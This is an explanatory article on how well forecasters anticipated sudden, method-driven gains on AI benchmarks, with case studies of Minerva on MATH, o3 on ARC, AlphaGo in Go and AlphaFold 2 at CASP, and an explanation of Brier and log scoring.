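# Forecasts made shortly before method-driven breakthroughs on AI benchmarks, and how they turned out

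## What is a method-driven breakthrough, and how is a forecast of one judged?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence largely with benchmarks, which are tests used to score and compare AI systems. Because the tests stay the same and the scores are public, the scores are convenient to forecast, and contests, surveys and betting markets have collected many such forecasts. Some were far off. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score on MATH, a set of about 12,000 school-level competition problems, to be 12.7% in mid-2022. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) that Google's language model Minerva had reached 50.3%.

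A benchmark's state of the art is the best score any system has reached on it by a given date, but someone has to decide which scores count. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that the questions concerned the highest "credibly claimed" accuracy among systems that followed rules such as not training on the test questions.

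*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 record curves from language and vision tests by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 climbed early and then levelled off, and 241, a little over a fifth, stayed nearly flat until a late burst. The shape does not show what caused a burst, which might have come from a new idea, a bigger model, or a research group turning its attention to a neglected test.

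A benchmark is resistant if scores on it stayed low for years while researchers were solving others. Resistance differs from saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the leading models scoring close to the ceiling and too alike to tell apart. If they score alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may start scores rising again. MATH fits the definition of resistance poorly because it came out only in 2021. The ARC puzzles, which are easy for people, fit better. OpenAI's GPT models went from 0% on them in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

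### Telling method from scale

A scale-driven gain is a rise in score that comes mainly from more computing power, more data or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A method-driven jump is a sudden rise that comes mainly from a new technique. Most real jumps combine the two. As a working test, a jump counts as method-driven if the previous method, made larger on the existing trend, would not have reached the score by that date.

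MATH is one of the few cases where the published numbers let one work this through. Google built Minerva from PaLM, an ordinary large language model, by training it further on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical web pages and papers. For the top score Minerva also answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, a trick called majority voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues give MATH scores for three sizes of model:

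| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM had about 67 times the parameters of the smallest and scored some seven points higher. If that trend had continued in a straight line, another 67-fold increase would have left PaLM at around 16%, and nobody was going to train such a model by June 2022. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM even without voting. By the working test, then, this was a method-driven jump. But the scores in the last column also double from top to bottom, so scale supplied a good part of the 50.3%.

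Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available model at the time. It scored 19.1%, while the published record was 6.9%. The old trend was therefore higher than published results suggested, though still far below 50%.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express the same counterfactual as a number, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with computing power C, they estimate C′, the computing power it would have needed to score as well without the new technique as it does with it. The gain is C′/C. For Minerva's extra training on MATH, they put the gain above 67, because the 8-billion-parameter model outscored one trained with about 67 times the compute. When they fitted a trend line instead, they got 1,700 for the training alone and 1.2 million with voting, though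 they concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

This measure is likely to give absurdly large numbers on resistant benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues point out that a large gain may only mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test, which is more or less what makes a benchmark resistant. Where the old method's curve is almost flat, matching even a small improvement would take an enormous amount of extra compute. The measure can therefore be used to identify a jump as method-driven, but not to determine how much the method contributed.

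A harder problem is that many methods help only at scale. The usual way to estimate algorithmic progress, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, is to credit algorithms with any improvement that growth in compute does not explain. This works if a new method helps small and large models equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents that case as an upward shift in the line relating capability to compute, with no change in slope. If the slope changes, the method's benefit depends on how much compute is used.

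The benefit of a new method does seem to depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to predict text to a modest standard, and 29 times as much to meet a stricter one. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which become more valuable with size. Their own experiments used models under 30 million parameters, so the large-scale figures are extrapolations. Still, a method that helps little in a small model can help a great deal in a big one, and then there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a jump between method and scale. The working test still applies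 because it depends only on whether the *old* method would have reached the same result.

Later jumps show the same mixture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, brought a one-off rise and then a trend two to three times as steep, on three of four measures. But around the same time, developers were also spending more compute on each answer and doing more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and ARC Prize ruled out compute alone as the explanation: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Using 172 times as much compute then raised o3's score to 87.5%.

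The size of a jump is a separate question from its cause. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. By this standard, neither AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of more than ten years. The result depends heavily on which earlier trend is used. Compared with the GPT models' rate of 5% in four years, o3's first score was worth more than fifty years of progress, but ARC Prize notes that brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. AI Impacts also warns that it looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. Any collection of famous jumps is selected in the same way, which will make earlier forecasts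 look too low.

### Five kinds of forecast

The record contains offhand remarks, survey answers, tournament distributions, market prices and bets, and people quote them as if they were interchangeable.

An offhand remark shows what an expert found natural to say, but it seldom includes a probability and often has no date. People also repeat the remarks that turned out to be embarrassing. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts had underpredicted progress even more than forecasters had. A year later, experts who had written down numbers, with a little money at stake, did better than generalist forecasters. The experts who volunteered may have been the more confident ones, but Steinhardt attributes some of their success to effort.

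A survey can show a group's median forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Most respondents came through social media posts and a newsletter, and the group leaned towards early-career people who expect powerful AI soon, so its median shouldn't be read as expert opinion. A median alone also doesn't show how unsure each person was.

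Tournaments fix that last problem by having forecasters submit a whole probability distribution and paying them for accuracy. This is the most informative kind of forecast, provided the entry form lets people record what they believe. One Hypermind participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, recalled that an early version of the site capped how wide a distribution could be.

If a prediction market contract pays a dollar when a benchmark is beaten, a price of ten cents implies roughly a 10% chance. Prices move daily, so they can show exactly when opinion shifted, but not who believed what. In a market with few traders, or one that locks up money for years, a price of three cents may persist only because nobody found it worth correcting.

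People who bet on a breakthrough put their names and money behind their view, but the bet gives only a rough idea of the probability they had in mind. Someone who takes an even-odds bet against a breakthrough shows only that they put its chance below half. If they lose, the bet doesn't show whether they had thought the chance was 2% or 45%.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability distribution for next year's best score. The median is the score they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% credible interval is a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually with 5% left over at each end. The outcome percentile is where the actual result falls in the distribution. In Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023, the results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.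 Both are unsurprising, but a forecaster whose results often fall at the 99th percentile is poorly calibrated.

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that events given a 10% chance occur about a tenth of the time. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster can achieve it by being vague. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) states the accepted principle that forecast distributions should be as concentrated as calibration allows.

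Two scores are standard for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a benchmark will be solved within a year. Let *p* be the probability given, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Some papers flip the sign, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), so it is worth checking which convention a table uses. Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

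Now let one forecaster give 10% to a benchmark falling within the year, and another 2%.

| Probability given | Brier, if it falls | Log, if it falls | Brier, if it stands | Log, if it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 2% | 0.96 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |

If the benchmark is beaten, both forecasters score badly. Their Brier scores barely differ, because a Brier score can never exceed 1, while the log score penalizes the 2% forecast much more and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The log scores differ by 1.61 because the first forecaster gave the event five times the probability that the second did. Log scores also add up over independent events, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) links them to the results of a bettor with logarithmic utility, someone who values each doubling of their money equally.

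This one result doesn't show that either forecaster was miscalibrated, because events with a 10% or even a 2% chance sometimes happen. It is real evidence for the first forecaster over the second, by a factor of five, but checking whether either one's probabilities match how often events happen takes many forecasts. Suppose the second forecaster had given a 2% chance to a breakthrough on each of twenty unrelated benchmarks, and three happened. If those probabilities were right, the chance of three or more would be under 1%, so one could fairly call the forecaster overconfident. If the first forecaster had given each a 10% chance and was right, three or more would happen about a third of the time.

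Questions about AI benchmarks are hard to treat as unrelated, because one new technique can raise scores on several benchmarks in the same few months, as reasoning models did. Twenty questions then provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones would.

Even a long record may not show which forecaster was better because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data accumulates. If benchmarks like those in the example above really fall 5.5% of the time, the forecaster who always gives 2% will get the better Brier score in the long run, and the one who always gives 10% will get the better log score. The forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. For rare, important events the log score seems the better guide, since it separates "unlikely" from "practically impossible"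 more sharply.

### Why the last two years matter most

A forecast made fifteen years before a breakthrough depends on guesses about future budgets, computer chips and researchers' interests, so if it turns out wrong, it is hard to tell which guess was wrong. Someone forecasting a year or two ahead can see the current record, the trend, the leading methods and perhaps the first papers on the technique that will soon break the benchmark. A miss is then some evidence of how forecasters handle new methods. Short-range forecasts can also be scored soon, while the reasoning is still on file and people can learn from it. Two years is a rough limit.

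Forecasts made very shortly before a result is published have another problem, which is that some people already know the answer. The Hypermind participant who complained about the form also stayed out of the MMLU question, because they had learned GPT-4's result months before the public did.

Even within the window, the exact date of a forecast matters. When the survey that Epoch AI analysed first went out, it listed the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, as 55%. o3 raised that to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the form several weeks later, but some respondents were still reasoning from the old number. Forecasts now become outdated faster than that survey's did. In mid-January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March,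 according to Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the prediction already looked clearly too conservative.

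## What did experts expect of computer Go before AlphaGo?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a newspaper forecast from that year that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", which ended up taking 18 years.

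In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won all five games of a private match against Fan Hui, the European champion. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Someone who forecast when computers would "beat humans" might have meant any of these wins. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, which makes pessimistic forecasts look less wrong than a date of 2015 would.

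### Where the trend pointed

From 2006 the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, described in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. The program plays out thousands of games from the current position, largely at random, and counts how often each move leads to a win. Moves that do well get more of the later trials, which improves the estimates for those moves. The programmer doesn't have to define what makes a position good, which nobody knew how to do for Go.

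These programs could beat professionals only with a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. The first result below comes from Hearn's *How long until a computer beats a pro*, and the rest come from computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and programs.

| Date | Program | Professional | Program's handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim | 9 stones | Program |
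| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu | 7 stones | Program |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi | 5 stones | Program |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones | Program |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones | Program |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho | 3 stones | Professional |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao | 5 stones | Professional |

The handicap fell from nine stones to four in under four years and then stopped falling. DolBaram also lost to Lian with four stones and beat him only with six, a month after AlphaGo had secretly beaten Fan Hui without a handicap. These are single games against different people, so they measure progress only roughly, but anyone extrapolating from them in 2015 had to decide whether the fast years or the flat ones were the real trend.

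In early 2009, Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth, had made a forecast based on computing power. One of MoGo's programmers had said that a version with twice the computation beat the original 63% of the time, an improvement of about half a stone. A full stone therefore needed four times the computation, or roughly four years of improvement in chips. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, and closing an eight-stone gap at four years per stone would take 32 years, until about 2040. Hearn knew that this assumed no better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) later found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Including that contribution shortens Hearn's 32 years to between 16 and 21, and moves the date to between 2024 and 2030.

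Other estimates gave broadly similar dates. On KGS, a server where people and programs play each other, Crazy Stone held a rank of 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. Professionals play at around 9 dan there, so at that pace a program would have reached their level in about 2020 and the champions' level some time after. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom assumed a faster pace of one dan a year and still estimated that beating the world champion would take "about a decade". The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating in 2011 while progress was quick, predicted 2015.

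### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network learned to predict an expert's next move from 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a thread on a Go forum, quotes DeepMind as saying that the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier attempt. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate which player was winning in a given position. The search could then ignore most bad moves and rely less on random play to evaluate the others.

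In March 2012, Althofer asked forum members in *Provocative Question* when professionals would start taking handicaps from programs. One Go player replied that programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength, because nobody had found a good way for them to evaluate a position, which AlphaGo's value network later provided.

AlphaGo also had far more hardware. It used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info, while Zen was playing professionals on a server with 20 cores. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a long analysis between the two matches, argued that nobody could tell how far ahead of its rivals AlphaGo was on equal hardware. One forum member pointed out that AlphaGo on a single machine still played at about Fan Hui's level and won most of its games against Zen and other programs after giving them four handicap stones, but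 another replied that the single machine was itself very big.

I̶t seems unlikely, though, that more hardware alone would have been enough.

Monte Carlo programs gained less and less from additional computing power. MoGo had run on as many as 3,200 cores, and a forum member who ran another program estimated that a second tenfold increase in computing power might add half a stone of strength. AlphaGo passes the working test for a method-driven jump, which is that a scaled-up version of the old method would not have reached the same result by the same date.

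### "Maybe ten years"

The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. After it beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap in March 2014, a Wired reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The article, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), added that even ten years might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about eighteen months later.

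Coulom gave no probabilities, so one can only guess how far off he was. If he meant a 50% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year, that implies just under 7% a year and about 10% for the first eighteen months. On this reading, the result fell near the 10th percentile of his distribution, which is early but not extremely so.

Ten years had been the usual forecast for some time. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave about the same figure in 2007. Hearn felt in 2009 that ten years was intuitively reasonable, despite what he had calculated, and one respondent to Althofer in 2012 gave ten years for a first even win over a professional. The forecast was quite good in 2007 and 2009, although Hsu reached it while expecting Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role. By 2014 it was much too long. Because the estimate stayed at ten years over those seven years, it probably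 meant "not soon" more than any particular date.

David Levy, a Scottish chess master, gave a later date. He had won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before the Lee Sedol match, he recalled telling "anyone who would listen" that world-champion Go would take until "2035 or thereabouts". His reason was that strong players could not explain why one position was better than another, so programmers had nothing to put into their programs. This was a good argument against writing Go knowledge by hand, but it didn't apply to AlphaGo, whose networks learned from the games themselves. Levy admitted the mistake and was glad he hadn't bet on it. His prediction is hard to score as a short-range forecast because he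 had been repeating it for years and gave no sign of having revised it.

The show of hands in June 2012 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the audience had just heard a story about overoptimism. The vote took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which some 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. When Go came up, Ken Thompson, a computer-chess pioneer and co-creator of Unix, recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a computer would beat the world champion. Others had made the same mistake earlier, including Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. But Thompson's own guess for chess had been 2011, fourteen years too late. The moderator then asked for hands on Go, starting at ninety years and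 working down in tens. Only one man spoke up for less than ten years, and people laughed.

The audience was clearly too pessimistic, but its show of hands doesn't yield a median forecast. On the recording, some people seem to take "ninety years" to mean "within ninety years" and others "about ninety years from now". A fair number raised their hands at ten years, and some of them may have meant ten or fewer. Many never raised a hand. A later retelling treats the episode as a collective failure by the world's leading computer scientists, but the audience also included people without a Turing Award, apparently among them the lone dissenter, who said, "I think it'll be solved in less than 10 years."

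### The people who expected it sooner

Brundage collected several dissenting views. At a conference in early 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. The game-AI specialist Alex Champandard recalled that experts at a gathering about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress. Brundage and others had also said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. Most of this appeared in print only after AlphaGo had won, so it has the same weakness as the pessimistic quotations, because people remember the remarks that suit the outcome.

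One optimistic forecast was recorded at the time. In early 2015, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a talk in Cambridge. Matthews, in *Go and AI*, reported the next day that Hassabis expected Go to be a solved problem, in AI terms, "by about 2016". Matthews, who had once taught Hassabis the game, added that DeepMind's program was already about as strong as he was, and that it did not come from refining the usual techniques. Hassabis had private information, but he shared some of it in the talk.

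The techniques behind AlphaGo were also public. The Chessprogramming wiki records that in 2014 two teams independently trained deep neural networks to choose Go moves. In the *Go and AI* thread, a player described how someone might combine such a network with Monte Carlo search, and said he had been hearing that computers would beat humans within a few years. He called the step to professional strength "a bit of a leap of faith". His comment fairly described the uncertainty in 2015, and was far from a confident forecast that computers would need another decade.

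The closest thing to a proper forecast from before DeepMind's announcement is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015). It opened on 22 December 2015, when the Fan Hui match was still secret. The crowd's estimate was around 20% before the announcement and 90% when the question closed on 1 March. The news surprised forecasters, but 20% for a single year is about three times what "maybe ten years" implies on the reading above. If the chance had stayed at 20% each year, the cumulative chance of success would have reached 50% in about three years.

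Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on Go, and without one nobody can say whether Coulom's view was typical. It does seem to have been common among Go players. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the Fan Hui match, told Nature that "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so", in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. AI researchers following deep learning appear to have been more divided. The common claim that experts thought Go was ten years away is therefore true of some experts, mostly those closest to the old programs.

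The pessimists were also wrong for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Most earlier programs had one or two authors, while DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. Levy said he was mistaken because he hadn't foreseen Hassabis taking up the problem. Champandard's colleagues had made their forecast conditional on that sort of effort. A forecast that leaves effort out can be sensible about the trend and still miss the date by years.

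### After the Fan Hui result

On 27 January 2016, the question for forecasters became whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol in March. They now knew the program's method and had the records of its five October games against Fan Hui, who ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world. But they did not know how much the program had improved since then. This mattered because, as CNRS News reported, DeepMind's own engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee.

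On 8 March, the day before the match, AlphaGo's forecast chance of winning was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Individual forecasts varied much more. On Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster (a generalist selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave AlphaGo 8%, and told another user who asked about it that part of the 8% was "playing the game". After AlphaGo won, that forecast received a Brier score of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for the crowd's 65%.

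Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI progress can come in sudden leaps, later recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and cited this as evidence that good forecasters miss such leaps. A reader looked up the two sites and found forecasts of 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and that both sites were open to anyone. The 8% forecast shows that at least one superforecaster was that pessimistic, but not what the group thought. His broader point fits the earlier Metaculus question better, because the Fan Hui result moved the crowd there from about 20% to 90%.

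In the forum's poll, 80 of 113 Go players picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo and 10 chose "too close to call". Some of the votes for AlphaGo may have been added after the result was known, since Uberdude (2016), a strong British amateur, congratulated seven people on picking the exact score of 4–1 to AlphaGo, and the poll now shows twelve. Uberdude had expected Lee to win easily, with "a big uncertainty" about how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Another member tried to estimate that improvement from Matthews's report. If AlphaGo had climbed from about 4 dan in February 2015 to 9 dan in October and kept up that pace, it would win 5–0, and if it had levelled off, perhaps 3–2.

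The experts Nature consulted, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, were more accurate. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on the human, but thought AlphaGo could beat the top players "within a year or two" with more work and computing power. Schaeffer was wrong about the March match but right about the top players, if Ke Jie's defeat is the test. In Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016), a researcher called it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". Once people had seen the method work, even the sceptics among them expected AlphaGo to beat the top players within months or a couple of years.

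Some forecasters then became too confident in AlphaGo. After Lee lost the first two games, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one more, or about 9% per game if the games were independent. He won the fourth game. In an April 2017 poll on the coming match with Ke Jie, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (pookpooi, 2017), 46 of 53 voters expected AlphaGo to beat both him and a team of Chinese professionals. One of them said they had voted "too close to call" the year before because that poll had no option for too little information.

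## What did structural biologists expect before AlphaFold 2?

Two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind entered a long-running biology contest. Structural biologists left a better record of their expectations than Go players had. They wrote dated essays and papers, a few of which named a target score.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are linked. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. Finding it by experiment can take years for a single protein. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists had about 170,000 structures by then, compared with 180 million known sequences.

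### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers about unpublished protein structures that they have just solved or are about to solve, so nobody can train on the answers. Teams receive only the proteins' sequences and usually have three weeks to send back models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing which team sent which. The proteins change from round to round, so scores could rise because one round's proteins were easier, and the organizers check for this.

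The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula. An assessor lays the model over the real structure, finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an atom is an ångström or two wide), and averages the four percentages. If 40% of residues are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70.

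According to the organizers' overview of the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), a random model scores 20 to 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many atomic details are too. A score of around 90 counts as comparable to experiment, partly because experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100, and partly because the best models of earlier rounds had levelled off at about 90 on the easiest proteins.

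Those easy proteins each resemble a protein whose structure is already known, which a program can use as a template. The free-modelling category contains the proteins with no detectable template, and it is the hardest test of predicting shape from sequence.

### The stall, the rise and the jump

The best median score across all proteins rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002 and stayed near there until 2018, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Free modelling scores were also flat for a decade, until a technique based on evolution raised them. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore line up the sequences of many related proteins (an alignment), look for positions that change together, and infer which residues are in contact. Better statistics and then deep learning made these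 inferences much more precise.

| Round | Precision of the most confident contact predictions | Best team's free-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| CASP11 (2014) | slightly above 20% | low 20s |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | about 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | about 58 |
| CASP14 (2020) | no further improvement | 87 |

The scores in the table are less exact than they look. The 40 and 58 come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a personal blog post about a chart by the Harvard biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi. The CASP11 score is inferred from AlQuraishi's remark that the gain in the following round was about as large as the gain in 2018. These three scores are means, while DeepMind's 87 is a median.

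The score of 58 came from the first AlphaFold. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether or not two residues were in contact. AlphaFold's neural network predicted how likely each of a range of distances was for every pair. The program turned these probabilities into an energy function, whose lowest point should be the correct shape, and then adjusted the model step by step to lower its energy. An academic, Jinbo Xu, had published a similar idea about distances a few weeks before the results. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's group and the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, together knew enough to build a program that might have rivalled AlphaFold. The 2018 rise was faster than usual, but the field was already moving toward the methods that produced it.

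### What people wrote before November 2020

AlQuraishi, who had competed in 2018 with his own program, made the most specific forecast. That December, he estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) that DeepMind had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one round. If the new trend held, he wrote, the mean score would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", and the problem of predicting the overall fold could be called solved. Elsewhere in the essay, he said something like a solution was conceivable within about five years.

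He hedged this heavily. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and he suspected that people had left the conference a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. On a stricter version of the score, the best programs were much further from a solution. He was also unsure whether there had been any detectable progress toward the accuracy that drug designers need, which is about 1 ångström around the site where a drug binds.

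Two other writers gave similar dates. The blogger automatic-ally calculated that about two more steps as large as AlphaFold's would take the score to 100. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (July 2019) put reliable scores of 85 "about four years or so" away. But the blogger was explicitly working from AlQuraishi's essay, and the KDnuggets article is worded so similarly that it probably was too. The three therefore amount to one forecast.

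The contest's organizers and judges gave no dates. In October 2019, Kryshtafovych and colleagues declared the problem of finding the right fold "essentially solved" for single proteins with enough known relatives, but wrote that "we are still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". They thought deep learning would probably bring further progress in 2020, but didn't say how much. In their slides on the hardest proteins, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, the judges Abriata and Dal Peraro named large proteins and alignments with few sequences as two remaining limits. The published assessment, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), proposed that future rounds also score side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, wherever the backbone was accurate, which implies that the judges expected better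 models soon.

Structural biologists mostly doubted that methods could get from a correct fold to accurate atomic positions. In 2008 CASP had added a refinement category for this step, in which teams try to improve a decent starting model. The organizers had assumed that learning from data could go only so far and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces. Those simulations were doing poorly. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) reported that only 7 of 32 groups in 2018 did better than they would have by returning the starting model unchanged. If atomic accuracy depended on such simulations, "a long way" was a fair description.

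As late as May 2020, the paper on *AWSEM-Suite*, a rival prediction server, opened with the statement that accurate and reliable prediction "remains difficult". None of these writers gave a probability, so we can't tell how likely they thought AlphaFold 2's result was.

### How far off an extrapolation was

On 30 November 2020 the organizers announced that AlphaFold 2 had scored above 90 on about two thirds of the proteins. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in free modelling. The next best team was about 25 points behind on the hardest proteins. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, noted that the organizers had found that year's set of proteins harder than the previous few sets.

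Three ways of extending the trend from the 2018 score of 58 give estimates for 2020 that are 11 to 19 points too low. AlQuraishi's figures imply a usual gain of about 10 points a round between 2012 and 2016, which gives 68 for 2020. Repeating AlphaFold's own gain of 18 points gives 76. AlQuraishi's forecast of 85 by 2022 implies about 72 at the halfway point. Any of these estimates would still have led a reader to expect a large improvement. The score reached 85 one round earlier than AlQuraishi forecast.

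Linear extrapolation usually overestimates progress near the top of a scale like this, because the remaining errors are the hardest to fix. A forecaster who took the refinement results seriously would have predicted less than 76, which was even further from the actual result.

By the measure AI Impacts uses, the jump was smaller than its reputation suggests. At a rate of 10 points a round, a gain of 29 points is about six years of progress in two, a discontinuity of roughly four years. Measured against the flat decade before 2012, the jump would be enormous. The same problem of choosing a baseline came up with o3 and the ARC puzzles.

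### What was new

AlphaFold 2 was a new design rather than a larger version of its predecessor. Earlier systems reduced an alignment to statistics about which pairs of positions change together, and gave the network only those statistics. AlphaFold 2 gave the network the aligned sequences themselves. It used attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input to weight most heavily, to process both the sequences and a table of the relations between pairs of residues. It passed information between the two many times, so a provisional estimate of the shape could influence which sequences the network drew on next.

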